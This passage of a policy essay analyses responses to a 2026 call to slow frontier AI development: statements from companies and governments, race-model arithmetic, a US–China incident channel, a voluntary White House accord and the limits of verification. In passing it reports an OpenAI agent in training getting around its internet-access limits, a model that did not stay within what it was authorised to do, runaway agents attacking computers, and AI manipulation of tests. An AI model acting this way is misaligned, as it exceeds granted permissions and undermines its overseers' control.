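Altman went further than the others. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, which is some evidence that one company's commitment can make another more careful. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

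Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk doubted research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse, but it would also leave companies with more powerful systems that outsiders could not examine, which could make rivals more suspicious.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In his view, a company could decide for itself when to delay a model.

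### The governments' replies

On 13 September President Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. The Hong Kong news service etnet reports that he also accepted the possibility of "guardrails", but complained that negative forces were exaggerating the issue. The next day he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

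CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports similar replies from Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulations into law would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

Johnson's objection was partly that the United States would lose ground to China. None of the three men argued that Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones. Cruz even granted, at least jokingly, that the American robots would kill. Their statements were about who should own the technology, so better evidence about Chinese safety practices would not answer them.

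China's Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September that "narratives of threat" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times had already called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik made the same complaint in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

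But Chinese officials did not reject safety measures. Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for closer supervision of data, algorithms and computing, though he also described AI as a new field of great-power rivalry. On 14 September the authorities released a new version of China's AI safety framework. A day later the Foreign Ministry said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control".

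Leia Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing saw calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. If she is right, China's refusal also had more to do with distrust of American motives than with the burden of safety measures.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wanted both a slower pace and a larger US lead over China, and the two aims were consistent. Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted the lead to be large enough that the United States could use part of it to work on safety. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing the technology forward. Anthropic has also argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

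Officials in Beijing could see the same plan as a way to make American superiority permanent. The offer could not show that the United States had no intention of dominating China, because a government with that intention could also gladly slow down without losing its lead while cutting off China's chips. A suspicious observer would expect such a government to impose chip controls like these.

In WYSO's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. The day after the essay appeared, the educator Stefan Bauschard asked in *The Race to What?* (2026) how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted.

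In the 2013 race model, when both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. Export controls could increase both the lead and the enmity, so they could either raise or lower that safety level.

| What export controls do | Lead | Laggard's enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Widen the lead only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
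| Widen the lead and anger the laggard | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured Chinese enmity. But if Amodei's plan made China hostile enough, it could make the race more dangerous even if it widened the American lead.

The New Indian Express criticises the plan on similar grounds, using the model by Roussel and colleagues. It calls Amodei's essay a "Subversion document", after the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In that model, the laggard joins the pause once it fears a disaster enough, and a shortage of chips doesn't make it more afraid. Yet Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. This is a good criticism of the plan as a way to persuade China, but it is less damaging to Amodei's main purpose, which was to give the leader enough room to be careful even if China refused.

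### The companies that paused alone

OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions in August and September are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop until rivals stop too. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

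On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

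Neither company waited for its rivals to make a similar sacrifice, though both may have mistrusted those rivals as much as ever. In the example with developers A and B, A accepted about 13 percentage points of added risk when it thought its own system was 95% likely to be safe and B's 50%. If an accident persuades A that its own system is only 60% likely to be safe, A will accept only about 3 points, because it now thinks its own victory would be nearly as dangerous as B's. At 50%, A has no reason to hurry, even though its opinion of B has not changed.

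The pauses therefore count against the claim that mistrust always forces developers to race. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it often makes them hurry, since the known pauses in August lasted only weeks and followed incidents that the companies could hardly ignore. A company whose agents break into other people's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop them. And because OpenAI and Anthropic, each other's closest competitors, were both dealing with similar failures, a short delay was probably less of a disadvantage than it would have been for one company alone.

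### Other reasons to refuse

Some who refused to slow down mistrusted both China and the people calling for a slowdown. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that large AI companies must not have "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026), he warned that this would stop innovation.

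The suspicion of a commercial motive had some basis. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took the essay as a marketing ploy. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, so a limit on everyone's progress might protect their position. But a commercial motive cannot explain everything, because OpenAI gave up a release and the July attack really happened.

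Commercial interest could also explain support for speed. Companies make money from chips, data centres and cheaper models, and companies that were behind had reason to oppose rules that might keep them there. Such companies could also sincerely fear China, so it is hard to tell from their warnings which motive weighed more.

Disbelief in the danger of AI explains at least some of Trump's statements better than mistrust of rivals does. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down, even if China is certain to stop. In the RAND model, the contest would then be a prisoner's dilemma.

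Wang disagrees, telling CBS News that the American government does consider AI risky but puts competition with China first. Trump's remark about guardrails fits her view better than his remark about a hoax. But his officials' conduct suggests that competition with China was not an overriding concern either. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that the administration had refrained from sanctioning Chinese companies accused of systematically copying American models. The article attributes much of the difficulty to Beijing's control over exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

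In these statements, neither Trump nor Johnson said whether he would accept a slower pace if China verifiably slowed down too. A refusal from either man would have shown that he had reasons to race other than doubt that China would slow down.

### What the governments agreed to in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington, and on 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

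The incident channel could help with a problem that had become pressing since July. If runaway agents from one country attack computers in the other, the victim may mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. A quick warning with technical details would let the victim check that explanation against its own records. But the channel does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

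Two weeks after refusing to slow AI development, the president was willing to endorse precautions. This suggests that he objected more to losing time against China than to safety measures in general. However, endorsing voluntary precautions requires little sacrifice, so the accord does not show that he would have accepted burdensome ones.

### Could a pact work without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. But Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that this confidence need not come from trust, or from agreement on privacy, censorship or military power. Neither government gains if AI escapes control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

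Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If they appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side would choose to comply.

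The New Indian Express offers a reply, though to Amodei's similar idea of limiting recursive self-improvement. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. The missile treaties of the 1970s limited weapons that satellites could count. No satellite can measure how quickly AI is improving itself, and from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

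This reply is strongest against the most important of Wagman's warning signs. Outsiders might notice a large increase in computing power, but they would need a company's records to learn how much research its AI was doing. Embedded evaluators could see those records, but each government would still have to believe the other country's evaluators. Wagman recognises this when she says that evaluators solve the problem inside a company and not between rivals.

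The amount a country could gain by cheating also matters. Suppose it would gain 10 by cheating and lose 30 if caught. If it kept the gain even when caught, cheating would be worthwhile only when the chance of detection was below one in three. But if cheating could bring a decisive advantage worth 1,000, a penalty of 30 would not deter it even if detection were certain. The other side would have to discover the cheating early enough to stop it. As under MAIM, each side would need confidence in its own ability to detect and respond to cheating, even though it would not need to trust its rival's intentions.

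Narrower arrangements require less trust between rivals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each reduce AI risks for their own security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She suggested that the two countries share good practice in cybersecurity and work together to prevent terrorists from misusing AI.

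Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du made a similar case in October in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They argue that both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains, and that doing so requires neither trust nor a slower pace. This makes such cooperation easier to obtain, but it also means that the cooperation would leave most of the race unchanged.

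### Whether the United States could slow down alone

By late October some researchers were questioning whether an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not just a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the work, that computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. The argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not.

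ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones, which lets them learn from published research, copy methods that already work and train on the outputs of American models. The article estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these benefits.

Suppose the United States leads by six months of progress and cuts its pace in half. If China keeps its old pace, it catches up in 12 months. If half of China's progress comes from following the United States, China's pace falls by a quarter and catching up takes 24 months. These figures are illustrative, but if the effect is anywhere near that large, Johnson could be right that China would not stop and still wrong that a modest delay would lose the race. The fear of losing would then depend as much on misjudging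 China's speed as on beliefs about its intentions.

Amodei (2026) drew a more limited conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He welcomed the incident channel and the White House accord but called for American legislation. He wanted laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, slow frontier AI development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These speed limits would forbid much the same thing as the red line in MAIM, but through law within one country instead of threats between countries.

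He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His other reasons, that AI would bring great benefits and that he believed companies could build it safely, do not depend on what China does. In a commentary of 2 December, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi presses him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant took part. His answer would help show how much of his opposition to a pause comes from mistrust.

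The same commentary reports trouble with the step that had seemed easiest, giving evaluators access. AI companies were letting them in, but without the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. If a company limits what evaluators can see to keep its secrets from competitors, those competitors will have less reason to believe the evaluators' reports.
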